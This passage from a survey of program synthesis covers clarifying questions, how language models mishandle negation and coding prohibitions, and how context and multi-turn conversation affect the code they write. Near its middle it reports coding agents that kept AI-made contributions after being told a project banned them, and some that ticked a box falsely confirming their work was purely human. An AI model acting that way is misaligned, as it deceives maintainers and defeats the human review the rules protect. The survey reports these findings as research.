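Users can also give wrong answers. If they answer the question about A incorrectly one time in three, and the synthesizer always uses their answer, its success rate falls from 90% to 60%, no better than guessing.

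In practice, a synthesizer has no data on how many users mean each reading. If it estimates this from the share of its own programs that follow each reading, and those programs have collapsed onto one, that reading gets all the probability and every question looks worthless.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this for agents on long tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. Agents that received either kind after about the halfway point did worse than agents that never asked, presumably because they had built too much on a wrong assumption.

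### Testing the question before asking it

Bugs can also make programs disagree and trigger needless questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with possible questions and then tests whether the answers matter.

A language model lists questions about the description and gives two plausible answers to each. CONTRA discards questions that the description already answers or that don't concern the required behaviour. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs based on the first answer and three based on the second. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each set give the same result and that result differs between the sets. It then asks the questions it kept one at a time, dropping any that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

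In the mixed-list task, one such question would be whether decimals count. Even if a model's programs would otherwise always count decimals, it can write programs for both answers once the question is raised. CONTRA can therefore detect some ambiguities that collapse would hide, as long as the model generates the question. Requiring two programs to agree also makes a single bug less likely to trigger a question.

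Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 unclear tasks and 80 complete ones from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark that lists the questions a synthesizer should ask. Each method could ask up to five questions per task. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Share of its questions that were on the list | Share of listed questions it asked |
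|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed more than 60% of the listed questions. The first column may underrate all three methods, since a sensible question counts as unnecessary if it isn't on the list. GPT-5.5 was the most cautious when it decided for itself. Of the questions it asked, 59% were on the list, but it asked only 15% of the listed questions.

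### Questions, tests and written specifications

A synthesizer can simply ask the user a question, but the user has to understand why the answer matters. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) addresses this in a system for particle physicists. Before any code is written, a language model picks out up to three risky phrases, explains why each is ambiguous, and offers two readings for the physicist to choose between, with a suggested rewording for each.

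The style of conversation also affects how often the synthesizer succeeds. In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote plotting code after a conversation with a simulated user who had the correct code. Without a conversation, it succeeded 68.4% of the time. A cooperative style, in which the model tried to work out what the user had in mind, raised this to 79.4%. A style focused on finding the implied question behind each request lowered it to 66.3%.

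A synthesizer can also show the user a test. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a synthesizer that does this. One MBPP task involves recognising lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`, which has two underscores. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts it.

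TiCoder scores each test by counting how many of its programs pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With ten programs, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores 0.11. It shows the user the test with the highest score, because either answer will remove a large share of the programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues asked 15 programmers to find the correct program among several suggestions. Participants succeeded 40% of the time without tests, 84% when they approved or rejected tests, and 64% when they had to supply the expected output themselves. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Both ways of using tests reduced the mental effort participants reported, and neither significantly changed the time taken.

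One task shows why supplying an output is harder than approving one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so 1, 2, 4, 6 should give 0. Everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Some people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards all the correct programs, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test. In a larger simulation, up to five tests raised the success rate by about 46 percentage points on average, but the simulated user never made a mistake.

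A synthesizer can also show the outputs of several programs and let the user choose. For the mixed list, it would offer 4.5 and 3. The user doesn't have to calculate anything, and the synthesizer doesn't present one output as the expected answer. If readings A, B and C all give different outputs on the same input, a single correct choice identifies the right one, so the success rate in the earlier example rises to 100% instead of 90%. The choices should include "none of these", because a collapsed model may not have produced the right output.

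A formal condition covers every input, whereas a test or a choice of outputs covers only one. For the mixed list, the condition could be that the result is a whole number from the list and that no whole number in the list is larger. A program could check this for any list without being given the answer. But the user has to read the condition carefully enough to notice gaps, such as the fact that no result can satisfy this one if the list contains no whole numbers. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, left richer conditions of this kind for future work.

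Users can instead write a long specification in ordinary language, but a longer description isn't always clearer. Jia and colleagues had ClarifyGPT answer its own questions from the examples in each description. With GPT-4o, the MBPP descriptions became almost seven times as long, and the success rate fell from 78.2% to 77.6%.

Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, found that a specification that suits one coding agent may be nearly useless to another. They had agents convert database scripts from Oracle's version of SQL to PostgreSQL's. When Google's Gemini worked directly from a specification made with Amazon's Kiro, only 2.3% of its output was valid SQL, and a second run confirmed the poor result. Rewriting the specification helped Gemini considerably. A specification's length did not by itself predict the quality of the code.

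### Do coding agents ask?

A wrong assumption can do more damage when a coding agent makes it, because the agent may change many files before anyone looks at the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask questions when an issue report is incomplete. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o had the full report and played the user.

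None of the six models asked questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, all six fixed significantly more issues than they did without a conversation, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

These gains may be larger than a real user would see. The shortened reports were vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write, and the simulated user always answered and knew which files needed changing. Some agents also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder often asked where the relevant files were, then searched for them anyway. It fixed 52% of issues when it was told the location and 55% when it was not.

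Requiring questions every time is impractical because many reports are already clear. When asking was optional, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling incomplete reports from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Rewording the prompt helped the other models only to a limited extent. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) proposes training a separate model to decide whether to ask and another to write the questions.

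More recent agents sometimes stop to ask, as some did in the 2026 tests of computer tasks described in the previous section. But Fang and colleagues' results suggest that they still miss most of the important questions. Fang and colleagues combined the two measures in the CONTRA table into a single score, F1, which is low if either measure is low. In one comparison where all three systems used the model Qwen3.8-27B, the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands scored 9.6% and 10.6%, while CONTRA scored 19.9%.

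Most of these tests involve single functions or repairs to existing software. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has agents build whole projects from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the project's overall design and how other programs connect to it. A wrong guess about either is much harder to correct than a function that returns 4.5 instead of 3.

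## How well do synthesizers handle negation?

A request to a synthesizer can use "not" to describe what the program should do, as in "list the customers who have not bought a coat", or to restrict how the synthesizer may write it, as in "do not use library X". A program that mishandles the first kind of negation gives wrong outputs. One that breaks the second kind of rule can still give the right output for every input, so ordinary tests won't catch it.

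### What does "not" apply to?

Suppose a shop has three customers. Ann has bought a coat and a hat, Ben has bought a hat, and Cai has bought nothing. The table shows three programs that someone might write for "customers who have not bought a coat".

| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignores "not" and lists everyone who bought a coat | Ann |
| Keeps the purchases that are not coats and lists the buyers | Ann, Ben |
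| Takes the list of all customers and removes everyone who bought a coat | Ben, Cai |

Only the last program is right. The middle one applies "not" to the item, so it looks for customers who have bought something other than a coat. Ann qualifies because of the hat. Cai can't appear at all, because the program looks only at purchases and Cai hasn't made any. With ∃ for "there is" and ¬ for "it is not the case that", the two conditions are:

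- ∃ a purchase by this customer whose item is not a coat
- ¬∃ a purchase by this customer whose item is a coat

If every customer has bought exactly one item, both programs give the same result, so the wrong one will pass a test on that data. The test data needs to include a customer like Ann, who bought a coat and something else, or Cai, who bought nothing.

"Does not contain a digit" and "contains a non-digit" differ in the same way:

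| Text | Does not contain a digit | Contains a non-digit |
|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes |
| a1 | no | yes |
| 12 | no | no |
| (empty) | yes | no |

A user can rule out the wrong reading with one well-chosen example. In Regel, for instance, the user could list a1 as a string to reject.

Without an example, the synthesizer has to get the answer from the structure of the sentence. A score built only from pairs of words and primitives, like the one in LAPS's translation model, can't do this. Consider the descriptions "contains a letter and does not contain a digit" and "contains a digit and does not contain a letter". They consist of the same nine words, so any given program gets the same score for both, although abc satisfies only the first and 123 only the second. The two matching programs also tie with each other:

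```
and(contains(x, letter), not(contains(x, digit)))
and(contains(x, digit), not(contains(x, letter)))
```

The programs use the same primitives the same number of times, so their scores are products of the same numbers and are equal. A prior that gives each primitive a fixed probability doesn't break the tie either.

Large language models don't have this limitation in principle, because they take word order into account. Whether they use that information reliably is an empirical question.

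### Do models follow a negated request?

*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reversed the goals of 100 programming-contest problems, for instance by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. Many of the tests still expected the original answers, as with the altered descriptions in Orchid, so the resulting scores are almost useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 95.0% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90.0% to 15.0%.

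One problem originally asked for the number of passengers over 60, and the reversed version asked for those aged 60 or under. For passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the answer to the reversed problem is 1. Claude, Gemini and a DeepSeek model wrote programs that returned 1, but the test marked them wrong because it expected 2. Qwen2.5-Coder's program ignored the change, returned 2 and passed.

The individual programs are more informative than the scores, and some contain real mistakes. One problem allowed either 12 or 9 to be doubled before the two numbers were combined with bitwise OR. Doubling 9 gives 30, and doubling 12 gives 25. The goal in the reversed version was the smallest result, but Gemini's program still computed the largest and returned 30.

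Gemini also reversed only part of a more complicated problem. The original procedure was to remove the largest number from each row of a grid and add the highest of the removed numbers to a score. The reversed procedure was to remove the smallest number from each row and subtract the lowest of the removed numbers from the score. Gemini's program subtracted the lowest of the removed numbers, but it still removed the largest number from each row.

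Database queries provide a little more evidence. In *FALCON*, Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) examined 100 queries from their fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model that had been scored as wrong. In four of them, the model had missed a negation and returned the opposite set, such as the winners in response to "Who did NOT win the award?" In 20, it had invented a condition. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the model gets a negated question wrong, which also depends on how many questions contained a negation.

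A much larger experiment measured this rate directly, but for answering questions instead of writing code. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in 37% to 71% of cases. Among recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52% of the time.

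Yoon and colleagues then studied the internal workings of four open models. They found that a negation has three effects:

- It weakens the recall of the original answer, such as "Madrid".
- It strengthens information about the kind of answer required, such as a city.
- It promotes a favourite alternative of that kind, such as "Paris".

The model doesn't reliably identify which answer to exclude, so it can fail if it recalls the original answer too strongly or if that answer is also the alternative it rates most likely. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

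In one model, a component that helps recall the answer normally gave 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain". This fell to 8.6% when the model handled negation successfully, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed and repeated its answer. Doubling the effect of negation on selected neurons changed the answer in about 41% of the failed cases, which is good evidence that the negation had affected the model, but too weakly to prevent the error.

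This mechanism may not apply directly to code. A programmer can express a negation with a symbol such as `!=`, whereas answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires picking one of thousands of other cities. The question is also strange enough that a model might reasonably treat it as a typo. The closest parallel in programming is a familiar problem with a familiar solution. Gemini may have looked for the largest value because it had seen the original problem many times, not because it misunderstood "smallest".

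### Prohibitions that go against habit

Models also violate prohibitions on how to write a program more often when those prohibitions conflict with what the models usually do. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each, two of which went against the models' expected defaults. The models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of those that went against their defaults. Replacing full sentences with compact tags such as "NO_TW", which banned the styling tool Tailwind, made no detectable difference.

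Of the 47 failures, 36 came from two web-page tasks. One banned inline styles, which put instructions about appearance directly into the page's elements, and models broke this rule in 19 of 21 attempts. The other required CSS Modules, which keep those instructions in a separate file, and models used inline styles instead in 17 of 21 attempts. The second task's instruction was positive, so negative wording can't explain those 17 failures. That task was partly unfair, because another rule required the whole program to be in a single file.

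Tang then tested eight prohibitions unrelated to web styling, each in nine attempts with one leading model. The model broke only the ban on `urllib`, a standard Python library for working with web addresses, but it did so in all nine attempts. Its code opened the network connection without `urllib`, as intended, but used part of the library to split up the address. The model may have interpreted the ban as covering only the connection, in which case the description was partly at fault.

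A simpler experiment measures the strength of a habit directly. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Let P₀ be the probability that the model would have used the word without the ban. The probability that it broke the ban was roughly

P(violation) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

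This gives about 5% when P₀ is close to 0 and 45% when it is close to 1. The ban had the same form in every prompt, so the ninefold difference comes from how likely the model already was to produce the word. Mentioning the forbidden word also sometimes raised its probability, but this explains only a minority of the failures. The increase occurred in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of those where it didn't.

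Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, found a similar pattern in more realistic work. They tested 12 models as coding agents on 60 tasks, with rules about things like workflow, code style and message format. To find out which rules opposed the models' habits, they observed what models did on tasks without the rule, though they used other sources to classify some rules. Every model scored lower on the rules that opposed these habits than it did overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

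That figure understates the effect, because rules that oppose habits make up about half of the overall score. The difference from the remaining rules alone is about 12 points (roughly 72% compliance versus 84%).

The exact percentages are uncertain, because a language model helped judge most of the results, and a second model agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. But the pattern also held for rules that a fixed program could check, where models scored 13.1 points lower on rules that opposed their habits than they did overall.

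### Are prohibitions harder than demands?

Huang and colleagues report that most failures involve rules that require action. This seems to contradict the common view that avoiding something is harder for models than doing something. The table gives the details.

| Type of rule | Times judged | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or sets a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 77.1% | 23.8% |
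| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| States a preference | 1,867 | 175 | 2.1% | 9.4% |

Demands cause most of the failures, mainly because there are more than three times as many demands as prohibitions. Huang and colleagues point out that the failure rates for the two are close.

Prohibitions were not harder in this benchmark, but this doesn't rule out that negative wording makes a requirement harder to follow, because an agent can obey many prohibitions by accident. An agent that wasn't going to leave temporary files behind will comply with a ban on them without reading it, but it can rarely satisfy a demand for a test report by accident. A fair comparison would word the same requirement both positively and negatively.

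*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) comes closest to testing how synthesizers handle negation. It compares ways of wording policies in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that many coding agents read when they start. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model, followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct instructions. Conditional wording also caused problems: Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of those worded as conditions. Qwen3-Coder-Next followed fewer than 1.5% of the policies, however they were worded.

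The best explanation for most of these failures is therefore that the instructions conflict with the way the models usually write code. Each of Tang's eight prohibitions had a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and the positive instruction to use CSS Modules failed almost as often as the ban on inline styles. Negative wording seems to cause some additional failures in some models, but its effect is less consistent.

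### When agents never read the rules

An agent can also break a rule because it hasn't seen the rule. Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions written with AI, often in files that coding agents don't load automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents problems to fix in 49 such projects. When the relevant file wasn't loaded automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%.

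The researchers then copied the relevant rule into a file that the agents did load. In a separate test, they told an agent which rule it had broken and gave it one chance to correct its work. The table shows the range of compliance across the four agents.

| Rule | No help | Rule in a loaded file | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
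| Do not contribute work made with AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Many disclosures were missing because the agents hadn't read the rule, since three of the four disclosed their use of AI much more often once the rule was in a loaded file. That doesn't explain the results for bans, because GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases after the researchers told it that the project banned AI contributions and asked it to withdraw. Differences in how often the agents ran checks seem to come more from habit. Without help, GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%, although both hardly ever opened the rules.

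To obey a ban on contributing, an agent has to abandon the task that the user gave it, which is a much larger demand than avoiding a particular library. Without help, agents also had 0% compliance with rules that reserved a step for a human, which can be worded without a "not". After feedback, only one agent complied with any of these rules, in three of nine cases. These samples are small, but they suggest that agents struggle to stop working, however the rule is worded.

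The 0% figure for bans may also exaggerate the problem, because the researchers counted prepared contributions as submitted. The user might still have read the project's rules and decided not to send the contribution.

### Rewording, training and automatic checks

The easiest remedy is to turn a prohibition into a positive instruction. The results of *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* suggest that this helps some models. Tang and Rana also propose it, but neither tested it. But a positive version doesn't always rule out the same programs. "Use `socket` for the connection" still allows `urllib` for parsing URLs, so a user who needs a complete ban has to state the ban as well.

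Rewording can also make the scope of "not" explicit. "Start with all customers and remove anyone who has bought a coat" specifies which list to start from and who to remove, so it rules out the reading that returns Ann and Ben.

Training is another option. Yoon and colleagues developed a method that strengthens a model's existing response to negation, with a stronger correction when it was more confident in its original answer. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The training target for each possible token is

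target = original logit + β × (negated logit − original logit)

where β is at least 1. The method chooses the smallest β for which some other token beats the original answer by a set fraction of the original lead.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 4 on the original question, a lead of 6. With "not" added, they score 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". If the fraction is one half, "Paris" has to win by 3. This requires β = 1.8, which gives "Madrid" a target of 6.4 and "Paris" a target of 9.4.

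Yoon and colleagues trained one open model this way on a single set of questions. It then changed its answer in 96.6% of new cases from that set, up from 58.1% before training. On five other sets, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Its accuracy on the original questions and its general abilities stayed almost the same. Ordinary fine-tuning produced similar increases, but mostly by teaching the model a small stock of replacement answers. None of this training or testing involved code, so any benefit for program synthesis is speculative.

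Automatic checks are more reliable for many coding rules, because a program can search the finished code for a forbidden library regardless of the model's habits. Language models are less dependable judges of their own compliance. When Tang had a model audit code against the rules, it was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11. But simple checks also need testing. The first version of Tang's checks reported 73 failures, and corrections reduced that to 47. It had, for example, counted forbidden words that appeared only in comments.

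Testing whether a program's behavior respects a negation requires well-chosen inputs. In the coat example, a test with both Ann and Cai would expose each wrong program, and the synthesizer could then try again. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that such feedback can work well when the correction asks for additional work, since agents ran nearly all the required checks after one message. Their feedback always identified the broken rule correctly, which a real checker might not.

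Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing bans on AI contributions with controls outside the agent, such as mandatory human review or an automatic check that blocks the contribution. An automatic check would have to detect AI involvement without relying on the agent to disclose it, because some agents in the study ticked a box to confirm that their contribution was purely human.

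## How do synthesizers handle meaning that depends on context?

The question "Where do they stop?" makes sense only to someone who knows that "they" refers to the flights just listed. Many descriptions leave out information like this, and the synthesizer has to recover it from context.

A synthesizer can look for context in earlier parts of the conversation and in the data or code that the program has to work with. For example, nobody can write a query for "active users" without knowing what the database records about users. The wording itself is also evidence, because a listener can work out what a speaker meant by considering why they chose those words over the alternatives. This is called pragmatic inference.

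*Context Dependent Semantic Parsing* (Li, Qu and Haffari, 2020) calls earlier messages "local" context because they change with every sentence, and calls databases and existing code "global" context because they stay the same throughout.

### Omission and reference

Jain and Lapata (2021), in *Memory-Based Semantic Parsing*, give an example from ATIS, a collection of questions to a flight database. The user first asks for all flights from Long Beach to Memphis, then types "What about 1993 June thirtieth". The user still means flights from Long Beach to Memphis but leaves out the cities, an omission linguists call ellipsis. The next question, "How about any day", removes the date. The user then asks "Where do they stop", and the synthesizer has to work out which flights "they" refers to before it can look up their stops.

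Jain and Lapata examined 20 ATIS conversations containing 134 questions. They found omissions in 26.8% of the questions and references in 7.5%, while 44% made sense on their own.

Filling in a missing detail is often easier than deciding which details still apply. In another conversation, the user narrowed the search to flights from Seattle to Chicago after 3 pm, then asked for all of that day's flights on Continental. The correct interpretation keeps the cities but drops the time limit, although the new question mentions neither. Jain and Lapata's synthesizer kept both and got the question wrong. It stored phrases in a memory with separate slots, so "from Seattle" could replace "from Chicago", but nothing caused it to clear the slot that held the time.

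This synthesizer retrieved the right data for 69.4% of the sampled questions with omissions and 81.4% of the self-contained ones. An earlier system that could copy parts of its previous query got 66.6% of the questions with omissions right, a difference of only one question in this small sample.

The full ATIS test set better shows how much the earlier questions matter. A simple neural network retrieved the right data 53.8% of the time when given only the current question, and 65.8% when also given the previous three. The best version with the slot memory reached 69.8%. Another system was given the same three earlier questions, but also used a grammar for SQL and matched words to database entries. It reached 73.7%, so some of the remaining errors probably had little to do with memory.

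Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How Far are We from Effective Context Modeling?*, compared 13 ways of giving a synthesizer the earlier questions, its previous query, or both. None was consistently better than simply joining the recent questions together. They also looked at which kinds of follow-up question caused the most trouble:

- **Noun phrases that point back**, such as "What languages are spoken in that country?"
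- **The word "one"**, as in "How much does each one weigh?" after a request to order pets by age. The synthesizer has to know that pets have weights and ages don't.
- **Substitutions**, such as "How about with the max MPG?" after a question about the car with the most horsepower. The new condition replaces the old one, whereas an ordinary follow-up just adds a condition.

Liu and colleagues think the first two are hard because the phrase often refers to only part of the previous question. "Those" is easier, since it usually refers to everything in the previous answer.

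### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A large language model can read the entire conversation each time it answers, so it does not need a separate memory. It can still make mistakes when the user reveals the task gradually.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks across several messages. One is a word problem about how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will say three hours, and then has to correct this to five.

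The researchers split 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including Python functions and SQL queries. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one new detail per message. The researchers didn't tell the model under test that more details were coming. It could answer at any point, and one correct answer counted as success. Each of 15 models attempted each instruction ten times.

Average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% with the split one. The loss averaged 39% of each model's original score on each task. The table gives success rates for Python and SQL as percentages.

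| Model | Python, complete | Python, in pieces | SQL, complete | SQL, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4 | 21.7 | 64.1 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 34.9 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 53.0 | 92.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 68.1 | 97.3 | 43.8 |

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers ran a control in which the model received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at 95.1% of their original level on average. The lower scores when the pieces came in separate messages were therefore caused by spreading out the information.

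Performance fell more on SQL than on Python in all five models. This may be because a late detail can change the structure of the entire query. For example, adding a year to a question about papers can force the query to combine two tables. A translation test supports this explanation. The two models tested received a document two sentences at a time and lost almost no performance, because each new message only added to the work already done.

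Models that reason at length before answering did no better. The two in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote answers about 33% longer than the other models', and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. In general, models proposed complete solutions too early, guessed at missing details and then kept relying on those guesses. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones in between.

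### Did the models lose ability or reliability?

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss in performance into two parts. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores over ten attempts, which is roughly its best case. Its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%.

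The researchers conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than ability. This is true in that a model could often still solve the task on a good run. But programs score either 0 or 100, and with such scores the two measures almost guarantee this result. Suppose a model that used to succeed in all ten attempts now succeeds in five. Its 90th percentile is still 100, so its aptitude hasn't changed, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 100. A user who gets only one attempt will get a correct program half as often.

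Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduces unreliability when the instruction is complete. For GPT-4o, unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instruction arrived in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30 points even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user. Output is never perfectly repeatable in practice, and one different word in an early answer can change the rest of the conversation.

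The researchers also tried repeating the user's earlier messages, either by restating every detail in a final message or by restating everything so far in each new message. The table shows average success over the Python, SQL, arithmetic and function-calling tasks.

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
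| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, all restated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the last row, GPT-4o had received every detail in a single message by the end of the conversation, yet it did 14 points worse than when it received those details at the start of a new one. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, was still hurting its performance. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new conversation.

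Breaking an instruction into very small pieces is artificial, and a real user might give most of the details at once. But in a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in just two parts. The simulated user was also unusually helpful in that it always supplied everything the model needed by the end.

### Newer models and new training

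Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The models improved most on Python, where some lost only 10% to 20%. These gains were far smaller than those with complete instructions, where many of these benchmarks are now close to solved.

The test's code is public in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), and other researchers have used the test to study remedies. They disagree about what needs fixing. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants, and that making them larger won't solve this. Its remedy is a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as explicit instructions before the main model answers. The mediator follows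 guidelines drawn from earlier successful and failed conversations. This automates the advice to gather everything into one message, but the mediator can also misjudge what the user meant.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trains the model to hold back while details are missing, and then to answer the final message as it would have answered the complete instruction. The model's own behaviour on complete instructions serves as the target, so training needs no outside answers. The paper describes the gap as "largely closeable" based on tests with five models, though with only about 100 instructions per task.

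Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, train a model to keep a short running summary and work from that. The model trained only on arithmetic problems split into pieces, but it also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. Even when it could see the full conversation, it did better than models trained on full conversations. Learning to summarise seems to have taught it to combine details as they arrived. It is unclear whether this carries over to programs, where dropping one small condition from the summary can ruin the result.

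### The same words in different databases and projects

Even a complete sentence can require different programs in different contexts. Suppose someone asks a synthesizer to list the active users. The table shows what the query has to check in three databases.

| What the database records | Condition in the query |
|---|---|
| Whether each account is active | `active = TRUE` |
| The date an account closed, left empty if it is open | `closed_on IS NULL` |
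| Only the date of each user's last login | `last_login >= ?` |

In the first two databases, the synthesizer can infer what "active" means from the data. In the third, the data shows that the description is incomplete, because someone has to decide how recent a login must be. A synthesizer without access to the database could not tell these situations apart.

The meaning of a description can also depend on existing code. "Take $5 off the total" means `total - 5` in a project that stores prices in dollars and `total - 500` in one that stores them in cents. Both programs run, and only the surrounding code shows which is correct. A project may also have its own discount function that checks whether a customer qualifies. A synthesizer that writes the subtraction from scratch would skip that check.

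Results on SParC, a collection of conversations about many different databases, suggest how much familiarity with the data matters. In the standard version, the test questions concern databases the synthesizer never saw in training. Jain and Lapata made another version in which every subject area in the test also appeared in training. Their best system answered 40.3% of questions correctly in the standard version and 55.7% in the new one. The share of conversations with no mistakes rose from 16.7% to 36.3%. The two versions use different test questions, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

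In 2026 tests of computer tasks by Huang and colleagues, agents succeeded far less often when the instructions omitted context such as which data source to use. Although an agent can look up the columns in a database by itself, it can't look up which of two databases the user meant.

Giving a model the database schema also doesn't make up for spreading the request across a conversation. In Laban and Hayashi's SQL tests, every model had the full schema from the start, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost more than half of its score.

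### What the speaker could have said instead

Suppose a user types "remove duplicates". As with the similar phrase in Orchid, this could mean keeping one copy of each value or dropping every value that occurs more than once, and the synthesizer can't tell which from the conversation or the data. But a user who wanted the second result could have written the much clearer "keep only values that occur once". The fact that they didn't is weak evidence that they wanted the first.

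The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model turns this into a calculation. It begins with a table of which phrases fit which readings, where 1 means that the phrase fits:

| Phrase | Keep one copy | Drop every repeated value |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove duplicates" | 1 | 1 |
| "Keep only values that occur once" | 0 | 1 |

The calculation then has three steps. Assume that the two readings are equally common among users.

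1. **A literal listener** divides its belief equally among the readings that fit the phrase. On hearing "remove duplicates", it gives each reading 1/2. On hearing "keep only values that occur once", it gives the second reading 1.
2. **A pragmatic speaker** chooses phrases in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to understand them correctly. A speaker who wants to keep one copy has only one phrase that fits, so they say "remove duplicates" with probability 1. For a speaker who wants to drop every repeated value, the two phrases have weights of 1/2 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives 1/3 for "remove duplicates" and 2/3 for the clearer phrase.
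3. **A pragmatic listener** asks how likely each kind of speaker was to say what it heard. For "remove duplicates", the answers are 1 and 1/3. Dividing by their sum, 4/3, gives 3/4 for keeping one copy and 1/4 for dropping every repeated value.

In symbols, with L₀ for the literal listener, S₁ for the speaker and L₁ for the pragmatic listener:

S₁(phrase | reading) ∝ L₀(reading | phrase)

L₁(reading | phrase) ∝ S₁(phrase | reading)

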